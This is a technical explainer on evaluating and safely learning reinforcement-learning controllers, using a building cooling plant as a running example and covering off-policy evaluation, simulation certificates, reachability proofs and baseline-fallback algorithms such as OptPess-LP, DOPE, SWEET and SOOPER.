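Off-policy evaluation estimates a candidate's cost from episodes that another policy produced, so the operator can screen the candidate before running it. The standard method, importance weighting, counts a recorded episode more heavily if the candidate would have been more likely to produce it. Let q be the recorded policy and π the candidate. The weight of episode i is a product over its decisions,

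w_i = Π π(a | s) / q(a | s),

and the estimated cost is

(1/n) Σ w_i C_i,

where C_i is the episode's total cost. The transition probabilities cancel, as they did in the cost gradient. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out over many datasets. This requires q to give some probability to every action the candidate might take.

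In any one dataset, however, the error can be very large. Suppose the recorded policy chose between a high and a low chiller setting by tossing a fair coin every hour, while the candidate chooses the high setting with probability 0.8. Each high setting in the records multiplies the weight by 1.6, and each low one multiplies it by 0.4. The weight averages 1 for any episode length, but the average of its square grows by a factor of 1.36 with every decision, so its variance after H decisions is 1.36^H − 1. A common rule of thumb converts this variance into an equivalent number of days with the candidate in control.

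| Decisions in a day | Variance of the weight | Equivalent of 2,560 recorded days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1,880 days |
| 5 | 3.7 | 550 days |
| 10 | 21 | 118 days |
| 24 | 1,600 | 1.6 days |

With 24 decisions, a day with equal numbers of high and low settings has a weight of about 0.005, and a day with only high settings has a weight of about 79,000. The candidate would choose the high setting at least 19 times on about two thirds of its days, but seven years of records would contain only about eight such days. The records would probably contain no day with 21 or more high settings, although a quarter of the candidate's days would have that many.

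Most estimates are therefore too low. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) considers this the preferable error when safety is critical, because it estimates reward, and underestimating a policy's reward does no damage. Underestimating cost, however, makes a dangerous candidate look safe. To err on the side of caution, the operator can weight 1 − C_i, the share of the day within the temperature limit, take a lower bound on its average, and subtract that bound from 1. With 24 decisions, the resulting upper bound on cost may be too close to 1 to be useful, but it won't be falsely reassuring.

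Several refinements reduce the variance:

- Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n introduces some bias but can make the estimate much more stable.
- *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) leaves out states that do not affect the outcome. If the setting mattered only during ten office hours, the variance in the example would fall from 1,600 to 21. If night-time settings did matter, leaving them out would bias the estimate.
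- Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tested the last of these on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. The rule was to keep the recorded policy unless a candidate had a higher lower bound on reward, calculated as the estimate minus a chosen number of standard errors. Using the doubly robust estimate gained much more reward than using plain weighting, which rarely accepted a policy very different from the recorded one. With the largest dataset, the doubly robust estimate was also at least as safe. Subtracting fewer standard errors made both methods less safe.

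Bounds based on standard errors assume that the average is roughly normally distributed. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that a few very large weights can make this assumption false, and that earlier researchers called policies that passed such a test only "semi-safe". *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) instead applies the empirical Bernstein bound to the weighted results. It studies problems with a single decision, so the weights are not multiplied across steps.

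None of this helps much with the cooling plant's own records. The old controller is deterministic, so q is 1 for the setting it chose and 0 for every other. A candidate that never chooses the old controller's setting at noon would have a weight of zero on every recorded day, and so an estimated cost of zero. If an operator had chosen the settings by judgment, nobody would know q, and *Bootstrapping with Models* rules out importance weighting in that case. It suggests fitting a model to the data and evaluating the candidate in the model. The estimate then depends on the model's accuracy.

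### Certificates from simulated trials

In a simulator, 3,000 trials may take minutes. Statistical model checking uses this speed to test a controller in randomly chosen scenarios until it either fails or has passed enough of them to support a certificate. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, build the check into training. A scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. Their method, published in July 2026, works as follows:

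1. Train a neural network on a small set of scenarios until it meets every safety constraint in all of them and reaches some minimum reward. The training makes random changes to the network's parameters and moves towards the changes that worked.
2. Test the network in newly drawn scenarios.
3. If it fails in any of them, add those scenarios to the training set and return to step 1.
4. If it passes them all, issue the certificate.

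The certificate gives 99% confidence that the network breaks a constraint or misses its minimum reward in at most 1% of scenarios. A single test would need 459 scenarios without a failure to establish this. The networks in the experiments passed well over 1,000 in a row. The longer run matters because each return to step 1 produces a new candidate, and so another chance for a bad one to pass. A network that fails in 1% of scenarios has a probability of about 0.00004 of passing 1,000 in a row, so the total risk would stay below 1% even after 200 attempts.

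The method produced certified controllers for all the simulated robots, including a humanoid that must not fall and six robots with speed limits. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci also applied the safety part of the check to 25 ready-made policies from a public collection, trained by standard reinforcement learning. Nineteen failed, so a high average reward is poor evidence of safety. Training took a lot of computation. The humanoid needed about 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or some 10,900 hours on one.

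The certificate allows the humanoid to fall in up to 1% of scenarios, so it is weaker than the guarantee the paper describes, which is that the humanoid never falls, whatever its starting state. The certificate also applies only to the simulator.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (August 2026) applied the same check to real machines, a pole balanced on a cart and a drone with four rotors, in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. Their method, Curr-ES, begins with a region of starting states from which a simple controller provably keeps an approximate linear model within its limits. It trains and certifies a network for that region, then expands the region in one direction at a time and repeats the process until no expansion succeeds. The final regions were 6.14 times larger than the mathematically certified ones for the cart and 224.04 times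 larger for the drone.

If these ratios compare volumes, both regions grew by only about 57% in the average direction, because the drone's state has 12 dimensions and the cart's has four. The guarantee for the larger regions is also weaker. The drone's original region makes up just 0.45% of the enlarged one, so a controller could fail from every state in the original region and still meet the 1% limit. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo tested the original regions separately and found no violations there either. Four comparison methods based on reinforcement learning broke the constraints in 7% to 20% of scenarios in the cart's enlarged region and in 15% to 54% in the drone's.

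On the real machines, the final networks balanced the pole and flew the drone through its course, even with a powerful fan blowing at them. The simple controller failed to fly the drone against the fan. Networks from the first stage of training, which had passed the same check for the smaller region, did worse than the final ones. The pole network trained without noise could not stabilise the real pole, and neither of the drone's first-stage networks completed the course in a more realistic simulator. So a 1% certificate from one simulator did not carry over to another simulator or to the real machine. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo conclude that the size of the certified region is a useful sign of readiness. That seems fair for two machines, but the size of the region does not bound real-world failures.

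A few real trials can correct for a simulator's errors. The operator runs the candidate on many simulated days, then replays each real test day in the simulator and measures the difference in cost. If the average simulated cost is 0.05 and the real days average 0.02 higher than their replays, the corrected estimate is 0.07. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to compute valid confidence intervals for real performance from a few real trials and many simulated ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that pairing real and simulated trials reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when their results correlate strongly, but gives no reduction when they hardly correlate.

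### Proofs about a model

A proof can cover every scenario in a model, including ones that random testing would almost never include. Reachability analysis does this by calculating every state the system could reach from a given set of starting states. If none of these states is unsafe, the controller is safe in the model.

For example, let x be the indoor temperature minus 24 °C, and suppose that under the candidate the difference an hour later is 0.5x + d, where the disturbance d is always between −0.5 and 0.5 °C. If x starts between −1 and 1 °C, then 0.5x is between −0.5 and 0.5 °C, so adding d keeps the next difference between −1 and 1 °C. The temperature therefore always stays between 23 and 25 °C, below the limit of 26 °C. Testing the candidate on any number of days without overheating could not prove this. The proof also holds if the candidate takes over partway through a day, provided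 the temperature is within that range. But if a crowded conference raises d to 1.2 °C for long enough, the temperature approaches 26.4 °C and exceeds the limit.

Cameras make such proofs much harder, since nobody has an exact model of how a road looks from every position in every light. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines proof with sampling. A second network is trained to generate the images a camera might capture from a given position, with an extra input that varies lighting, road texture and other surroundings. For each of 2,000 randomly drawn starting states, verification software tries to prove that the vehicle will stay in its lane for a set number of steps, whatever images the generator produces. The software overestimates the range of reachable states, so it may reject a safe start but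 won't approve an unsafe one.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all starting states that are safe is then at least

(share of the sample with a proof) − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ),

where N is the sample size. This is Hoeffding's inequality again. With N = 2,000 and 99% confidence, the last term is 0.036, so even a perfect result would certify only 96.4% of starting states. For a perfect sample, the rule for clean trials would certify about 99.8% from the same data.

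Ma and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator, a simulated car and a small physical car on a model road. It gave substantially higher bounds than three earlier methods, with similar driving performance. The guarantee assumes that the vehicle's equations of motion are correct and that the generator can closely match any image the real camera might record. For the physical car, they adapted the generator using only 400 labelled photographs. The images were greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't yet handle high-resolution images.

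| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SMC-ES | At most 1% of simulated scenarios fail, with 99% confidence | Real scenarios resemble the sampled ones, and the simulator is accurate |
| Curr-ES | The same, for starting states drawn evenly from a stated region | The same, and real starts are not concentrated where the controller fails |
| Semi-probabilistic verification | A minimum share of starting states is safe for a set number of steps, whatever the image generator produces | Correct equations of motion and an image generator that covers what the camera sees |

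None of these guarantees directly bounds the expected cost in a real building. If the simulator were accurate and the scenarios were typical days, a 1% limit on days with any violation would also limit the expected cost to 0.01.

### Accepting, rejecting or retesting

The operator should settle the rules before seeing any test results:

1. Write down the cost, the target, the confidence level, the conditions the test must cover and the number of test days. For the cooling plant from October to May, the target might be 0.07 with 99% confidence.
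2. Choose one candidate using other data and make no further changes to it. For an old controller, go through the checklist for systems in service first.
3. Screen a new candidate in a simulator or on recorded data, and reject it if the pessimistic estimate is above the target. A good result at this stage only earns it a real trial.
4. Run the trial so that a bad candidate can do little harm, with the old controller in charge on most days.
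5. Calculate an upper and a lower bound on the candidate's true cost, allowing for any dependence between days. Accept it if the upper bound is at or below the target, reject it if the lower bound is above the target, and otherwise retest it.

With 243 independent days and the kl inequality, the last step would work like this:

| Average cost in the test | Lower bound | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
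| 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.060 | Accept |
| 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.090 | Retest |
| 0.15 | 0.090 | 0.228 | Reject |

In the middle case, the operator could also accept the candidate with a margin of 0.01 instead of 0.03, but learning would then be slower. If the operator retests a candidate, the two tests must share the permitted probability of wrongly approving it. If that probability is 0.5% for each test, a candidate that averages 0.04 needs about 655 days in total instead of 570.

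An old controller's log already contains those days, but a new candidate has to be run to collect them. Choosing it with probability 1/16 each morning, as in the plan for collecting an imitator's mistakes, gives only 15 test days a season, so 570 days would take about 38 seasons. The operator can shorten this by running the candidate more often as evidence accumulates. After 15 days with an average cost of 0.04, the upper bound on the candidate's cost is about 0.36 instead of 1, so it could run on 18% of days without raising the expected cost of the mixture above 0.10. Each increase requires another look at the data, which the operator has to count when dividing up the permitted error.

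If a candidate fails, engineers can use the days on which it failed to improve it, as SMC-ES does with failed scenarios. The improved version is a new candidate, so they need to test it on new days.

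## How a learner uses the baseline, and what a thin margin costs

A baseline that has passed its tests can protect a learner by serving as a fallback, running whenever the learner can't yet show that its own choice is safe. The fallback can run for whole episodes or take over partway through one. Another approach trains the learner to behave much like the baseline, but this similarity does not by itself keep the expected cost below the threshold.

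### Fallback for whole episodes

OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues, chooses one policy for each episode. In the cooling plant, it would do the following every morning:

1. Use the data from all earlier days to estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs.
2. Add a penalty to each estimated cost, larger for actions with little data, and calculate the old controller's pessimistic cost from the results.
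3. If that cost is at least (τ + c0)/2, run the old controller all day. With τ at 0.10 and c0, the old controller's expected cost, at 0.04, this limit is 0.07.
4. Otherwise, consider every policy whose pessimistic cost is at most 0.10. Add a bonus to the estimated reward of actions with little data, and run the policy with the highest total.

The bonus encourages the learner to try unfamiliar actions, and the penalty limits how often it can try them. If the learner left the old controller as soon as that controller's pessimistic cost fell just below 0.10, hardly any other policy would pass. If it waits until that cost falls to 0.07, it can run a policy with a pessimistic cost of 1 with probability 1/31 and the old controller otherwise, because 1/31 × 1 + 30/31 × 0.07 = 0.10. As the learner collects more data and the old controller's estimate falls towards 0.04, that probability can rise towards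 1/16.

The penalty for each state, action and hour is

(1 + H|S|) × √(Z/N).

Here H is the number of decisions in a day and |S| is the number of states. N is the number of earlier days on which the learner took that action in that state at that hour, or 1 if there were none. Z is a logarithm that grows slowly with the planned number of days.

In the version of the plant with 100 states, five settings and 24 decisions, the threshold is 2.4 hot hours. The penalty for a setting the learner has never tried is more than 10,000 hot hours, although a day has only 24 hours. The learner can't leave the old controller until that controller's own penalties add up to less than 0.72 hot hours. This would take about 3 × 10¹¹ days even if every day under the old controller were identical, so that N grew as fast as possible.

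The penalty is so large because the proof must hold for every possible plant with that many states. An operator who could show that similar temperatures lead to similar results might justify a much smaller penalty. Old logs could also shorten the wait, provided they include all the states, settings and costs and the equipment hasn't changed. At first, OptPess-LP only runs the old controller and records what happens, which the plant may already have been doing for years.

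### DOPE: more optimism, less waiting

Liu and colleagues did not test OptPess-LP in experiments. When Bura and colleagues implemented it, it kept using the baseline policy for long stretches. They attribute this to its pessimism about cost, which they say discourages exploration too strongly.

Their own algorithm, DOPE, runs the baseline for a number of episodes that it calculates in advance. It then searches over policies and plausible models of the system together, and may use whichever model makes a policy look best. Its penalty also accounts for the variance of the estimated probabilities, so it shrinks faster for transitions that are nearly certain.

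DOPE judges a policy by the most favourable model but adds a penalty to the estimated cost. Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true cost exceeds the estimate by no more than this penalty. If a policy has an estimated cost of 0.06 and a penalty of 0.035, its true cost is then at most 0.095, so it is safe to run.

The extra optimism also lowers the bound on regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best safe policy. DOPE's bound is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √|S|, which is 10 for a plant with 100 states.

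Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on small simulated problems, averaging over 20 runs. In one, an agent on a circle of three states can move to the next state or stay put, but may stay put at most three times in six steps, on average. In another, a wireless base station streams media to a device. At each step, its fast service delivers a packet with probability 0.9 and its slow service with probability 0.1. The station has to keep the device's buffer from running empty while using the fast service for at most five of the ten steps, on average. In both problems, the baseline was the best policy for a limit one fifth of the actual one.

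| Algorithm | Violations | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP, which has no baseline | Many | Low |
| AlwaysSafe, a heuristic that suits only the circle problem | None | Did not slow to the square-root rate during the experiment |
| OptPess-LP | None | Grew in a straight line for a long time |
| DOPE | None | Grew in a straight line at first, then slowed |

Regret grows linearly while the learner runs the baseline, because the learner loses the same amount of reward every episode. On the streaming problem, OptPess-LP still had not explored enough to slow the growth of its regret when DOPE's had already slowed.

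These results support DOPE's design, but the conditions were favourable. The problems were tiny, and the baselines had a margin equal to 80% of the limit, compared with 60% for the cooling plant. The length of DOPE's first stretch is proportional to |S|²|A|H⁴ divided by the square of the margin, where |A| is the number of actions. Without constants and logarithms, this formula gives about 4,000 episodes for the circle problem and 8 billion days for the cooling plant.

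### SWEET: exploring before anyone sets the reward

SWEET, by Huang and colleagues, explores without any reward. It runs the policy with the most uncertain outcome among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is low enough. Exploration ends when the model is accurate enough for every policy. The learner can then calculate a good safe policy for any reward, and for a different cost limit, without further trials. This would suit a cooling plant whose electricity tariff changes every year.

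In the version for systems with a modest number of states, the learner can leave the baseline once the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below τ − κ/2, which is again 0.07. Another version, for systems with very many states whose transitions depend on a few hidden features, sometimes acts at random to collect more varied data. With κ = 0.06, it would choose a setting at random with probability 1% at each of two steps in an episode. These random choices could add up to 0.02 to the expected cost, so other policies have to meet a limit of 0.08 instead of 0.10. The baseline's pessimistic cost has to fall below 0.06 before the learner can leave it.

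SWEET's model must also be accurate for policies that are too dangerous to run, since a later task may have a different cost limit. The learner gets this information from mixtures that include a dangerous policy with small probability. Huang and colleagues design their measure of uncertainty so that a mixture is at least as uncertain as the weighted average of its parts. If a mixture with a 1/31 chance of running the dangerous policy has an uncertainty of at most 0.001, the dangerous policy's uncertainty is at most 31 times that, or 0.031. With a thinner margin, the mixture must include the dangerous policy with a smaller probability, so the learner needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

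### What the bounds imply about the margin

If the old controller's expected cost were 0.07 instead of 0.04, the margin would shrink from 0.06 to 0.03. The largest safe share for a policy that might overheat the building all day would fall from 1/16 to 1/31, so collecting the same number of trial days would take almost twice as long.

The bounds on regret reflect this. For OptPess-LP over K episodes, regret is at most about

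(H³/κ) × √(|S|³|A|K) + H⁵|S|³|A| / min(κ, κ²),

apart from constants and logarithms, where κ is τ − c0. Halving κ doubles the leading term. Since the average loss per day shrinks only with the square root of K, the learner would need four times as many days to guarantee the same average. The other term does not grow with K, apart from logarithms. Where κ² is the smaller of the two quantities in its denominator, halving κ quadruples it. The paper's formula measures the plant's margins in hot hours, as 1.44 and 0.72, so here the term would grow by a factor of about 2.8.

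The table shows how much each part of the bounds would grow if the margin were below 0.06. The last column uses 0.01, the margin that one season of the old controller's records supports.

| Part of the bound | Grows as | Margin of 0.03 | Margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading regret term, OptPess-LP and DOPE | 1/κ | × 2 | × 6 |
| DOPE's first stretch on the baseline | 1/κ² | × 4 | × 36 |
| SWEET with few states, the term for the baseline | 1/κ² | × 4 | × 36 |
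| SWEET with hidden features, the term for the baseline | 1/κ⁴ | × 16 | × 1,296 |

These are all upper bounds, so the actual regret may hardly change when a bound doubles. In DOPE's experiments, baselines with thinner margins gave slightly lower regret, despite their larger bounds.

A probable reason is that a less cautious baseline earns more reward while the learner is still running it. If a baseline keeps the learner waiting four times as long but loses only a tenth as much reward each day, the total loss during the wait is 60% smaller. Running every chiller at full output might give the widest margin, but it could be an expensive way to start. A better way to widen the margin is to collect more records of the same controller. With three seasons of records instead of one, the operator could claim a margin of about 0.034 instead of 0.01.

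Huang and colleagues conclude that safety adds almost nothing to the number of episodes SWEET needs, up to constant factors. When the target accuracy is fine enough, the leading term in the bound for few states does not depend on κ. But that term is divided by the square of the distance between the threshold and the lowest possible expected cost. With a threshold of 0.10, the distance is at most 0.10, so dividing by its square alone makes the term at least 100 times larger than in unconstrained exploration.

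### Fallback partway through an episode

OptPess-LP, DOPE and SWEET cannot intervene once an episode has begun. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, checks before every action. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then running the baseline for the rest of the episode. If the sum is below the budget, the learner takes the action. Otherwise, the baseline takes over until the episode ends.

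A warm day in the cooling plant, with a budget of 0.10, might go like this:

| Time | Cost so far | Pessimistic cost still to come | Sum | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 | Learner |
| 1 p.m. | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | Learner |
| 2 p.m. | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.092 | Learner |
| 3 p.m. | 0.042 | 0.070 | 0.112 | Baseline, until midnight |

The protection at 3 p.m. comes from the check at 2 p.m., which allowed that hour's action only because the baseline could then finish the day with an average total of at most 0.092. As in the other algorithms, the guarantee limits the expected cost, so the total can still exceed 0.10 on a given day.

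The baseline now has to cope with situations it would not have caused, and its records may not cover them. SOOPER therefore predicts the remaining cost with a learned model, adding a penalty for the model's uncertainty. If the prediction is too high, the baseline takes over earlier than necessary and the plant loses some reward. If it is too low, the baseline takes over too late to keep the expected cost within the budget.

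Wendl and colleagues assume that, from every state, the baseline's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. If this assumption fails, the learner may never reach the best safe policy. Instead, it approaches the best policy from which the baseline could always take over and still keep the expected cost within the budget. For example, if the baseline is an old controller that cools a hot building slowly, the learner could never let the building get warm, even if a better controller could do so safely.

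This result does not cover a baseline that exceeds the budget from the usual starting state, because the safety proof requires that the baseline can be run safely from the first step of an episode.

The bound on SOOPER's regret also depends on a gap. Unlike κ, this gap is the smallest amount of budget that would remain if the baseline took over from the best safe policy at any point. Halving the gap quadruples part of the bound. A baseline with a wide margin at midnight could still slow learning if it performs badly in the states the best policy passes through in the afternoon. The gap may also be very small because the best policy uses almost the whole budget to earn more reward.

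### Training the learner to need fewer takeovers

SOOPER trains its policy in a learned model of the system. A simulated episode ends whenever the check would hand control to the baseline, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would have earned from that point. Training therefore favors avoiding a takeover only if the learner can earn more by keeping control. A bonus for uncertain states steers the learner toward collecting useful data.

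Wendl and colleagues tested this by removing the early endings. In simulations of swinging up a pole and driving a race car, the learner's costs stayed high without the early endings, whereas with them its costs fell and the baseline took over less and less often.

They also combined SOOPER's check with CRPO, the method that alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. The combination was also safe, but it learned more slowly and earned less reward than SOOPER. The check therefore seems to provide most of the safety, and SOOPER's training method seems to make learning faster.

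### How SOOPER compared with other learners

The main comparison used five simulated tasks. All the methods began with the same policy, which came from a simulator with slightly wrong dynamics. CRPO and primal-dual training, which uses an adjustable weight on cost, have no safety guarantee during learning.

SAILR (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) is a more similar competing method, since it also switches to a backup policy and ends the training episode when it does. According to Wendl and colleagues, SAILR's guarantee of a good final policy depends on these interventions becoming rare, and the SAILR paper gives no conditions that ensure this.

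For each task, Wendl and colleagues recorded the highest average cost at any time during training. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the limit on the same task. It also stayed safe when balancing a pole from camera images, and when Wendl and colleagues randomly disturbed its actions by up to an eighth of their full range.

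In another test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and the starting policy had learned only from 2 million recorded transitions. SOOPER again stayed safe and did better than SAILR, CRPO and primal-dual training.

The last experiments used a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the starting policy's reward and kept the average cost within the limit throughout. The cost of touching a tyre depended on the car's speed, so a policy could meet the limit despite an occasional gentle collision. SOOPER also improved safely on a starting policy trained from recorded driving. These trials didn't include other methods, so they show that SOOPER can work on a real machine but not that it works better than SAILR there.

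Wendl and colleagues also tested in simulation how much a useful baseline helps. They made the robot's goal harder to find by halving its radius. SOOPER used a baseline that had learned to reach the larger goal. SAILR started learning from the same policy, but its backup only braked the robot. Both were safe, and SOOPER learned faster. Versions that used either backup but trained the learner's own policy from scratch did not master the task within 200 episodes. So an emergency stop may be enough for safety, but a baseline that can already do a similar task also gives the learner a good starting point.

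But the baseline does not have to be nearly optimal. On a harder version of the robot task, SOOPER reached the same final performance from three safe starting policies that differed in caution.

### Staying close to the baseline

A learner can also stay in control throughout while its training discourages it from moving too far from the baseline. SPACE, a method by Yang and colleagues, for example, starts from a baseline that may be unsafe. After each step to raise reward, it brings the policy back within an allowed distance of the baseline, then to where the estimated cost meets the limit.

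The allowed distance starts small and grows whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous update. The increase is proportional to the square of the gap between the current cost and the limit. With a limit of 0.10, a cost of 0.16 widens the distance 36 times as much as a cost of 0.11.

SPACE lets the learner move further from the baseline when cost rises. This makes sense for an unsafe baseline, because every policy near it may exceed the limit. With a safe baseline, the rule is counterproductive, because it lets the learner move further from a policy known to be safe. SPACE therefore depends on its last step for safety. That step uses approximations and estimated costs, so it does not guarantee that every policy during training is safe.

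Adjusting the distance helped in experiments. On a task where a simulated robot moves in a circle, SPACE earned 2.3 times as much reward as a version with a fixed distance. In a car-racing game where the brakes could be used at most five times, SPACE's baseline came from a human player's data and earned very little reward. The learner first moved closer to the human's driving and later away from it, and finished with much more reward while staying within the limit.

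Yang and colleagues also compared a high-reward baseline that exceeded the cost limit with one that had almost no cost. Learning was faster with the unsafe baseline at first and with the safe one later. SPACE met its limits at least twice as fast as competing methods, which is valuable in a simulator, but it did not avoid violations entirely.

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, set a stricter requirement, which is that the learner should never visit an unsafe state during training. They assume a baseline that stays in safe states but acts partly at random, so that it produces varied data. When there are only a few possible actions, the policy they derive has the form

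π(a | s) ∝ π_b(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

where π_b is the baseline, Q(s, a) is a learned estimate of future reward, and λ determines how strongly the training favours staying close to the baseline. The policy can make the baseline's actions more or less likely, but it can't use an action that the baseline never takes.

If every possible sequence of the baseline's actions is safe, changing their probabilities can't make the learner unsafe. A baseline that only meets a limit on expected cost doesn't give this protection. Suppose that each morning the cooling plant's baseline chooses a low chiller setting with probability 0.05 and a high setting otherwise. The low setting has a cost of 0.30 and the high setting has a cost of 0.02, so the expected cost is 0.034. If the low setting saves enough energy to make its Q value 3λ higher than the high setting's, the formula raises its probability to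 0.51. The expected cost then rises to 0.16, well above the threshold, although the learner uses only the baseline's own actions.

A deterministic controller always chooses the same action in a given state, so changing the probabilities would leave the learner with the same policy. Lim and colleagues suggest several options, including training a neural network to imitate a controller and adding random noise to its actions. In the cooling plant, the noisy version would be a new candidate.

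### How close is close enough

A strict enough limit on the distance would preserve safety. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's distribution of whole days from the baseline's. The kl inequality used for testing a candidate has a counterpart here. If the baseline's expected cost is 0.04, the learner's can't exceed 0.10 unless D is greater than

0.10 × ln(0.10/0.04) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.96),

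or about 0.034. In the example with the low setting, D is 0.87, about 26 times this limit. If the baseline's expected cost is 0.07, the limit falls to 0.006. Halving the margin therefore makes the permitted distance more than five times smaller.

The calculation works only if the learner stays close to a policy that is safe. When the baseline is an imitator, staying close to it can allow behaviour the expert would never show. In an unfamiliar state, the imitator may have no basis for ranking five chiller settings and so give each a probability of 0.2. If the learner always chooses the worst setting in that state, it adds only ln 5, or about 1.6, to its divergence from the imitator. Its divergence from an expert who never chose that setting would be infinite.

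If the learner makes one such choice on 2% of days, this adds about 0.032 to D, which is within the limit of 0.034. The expected cost would rise by at most 0.02 in the office, but in the vaccine store the learner could spoil the stock one day in 50.

Lim and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They say that a policy fitted to safe data is not strictly guaranteed to be safe when it runs, because it may assign some probability to behaviour that is not in the data. They therefore use such a policy only to guide learning from recorded data.

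### Warning signs after the handover

If fallback never becomes less frequent, the plant may be safe but the learner is of little use. In a whole-episode algorithm, the operator can track the baseline's pessimistic cost. Suppose that after 100 days the estimated cost is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.11, for a total of 0.15. If the estimate stays the same and the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of days, the total should be about 0.095 after 400 days and fall below 0.07 after about 1,350.

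If the total instead levels off at 0.08, the baseline's true cost is probably about 0.08. The margin is then 0.02, not 0.06, and the operator should recheck the baseline's records. Reducing the penalty until the learner explores would remove the protection when the evidence for the baseline has weakened.

A measured cost above the pessimistic estimate is more serious. A single bad day proves little, so the operator should compare averages over many days. Suppose the learner's policies have an average pessimistic cost of 0.09. If the days are independent and the estimates are correct, the chance of measuring an average of 0.20 or more over 82 days is at most 1%. For an average of 0.40 or more, the same limit holds after only 14 days. Checking the results every day requires a stricter test.

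The operator should then stop the learner, since its other safety estimates depend on the same model. Going back to the old controller may not be safe, because a worn chiller or a drifting sensor could have raised that controller's cost too. If the cause is unclear, running every chiller at full output is a better temporary choice, as long as they still have enough capacity.

When the baseline can take over partway through a day, the operator should also record the state at each takeover and the predicted and actual remaining cost. If the building was above 26 °C at 15 of 20 takeovers, but the old controller's records contain only three such hours, those records provide little evidence that the controller can recover from those temperatures. The operator should make the baseline take over at a lower temperature until engineers have tested it from warmer starts. They could let the empty building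 warm up on a weekend and measure how quickly the old controller cools it, allowing for the extra heat of a workday.
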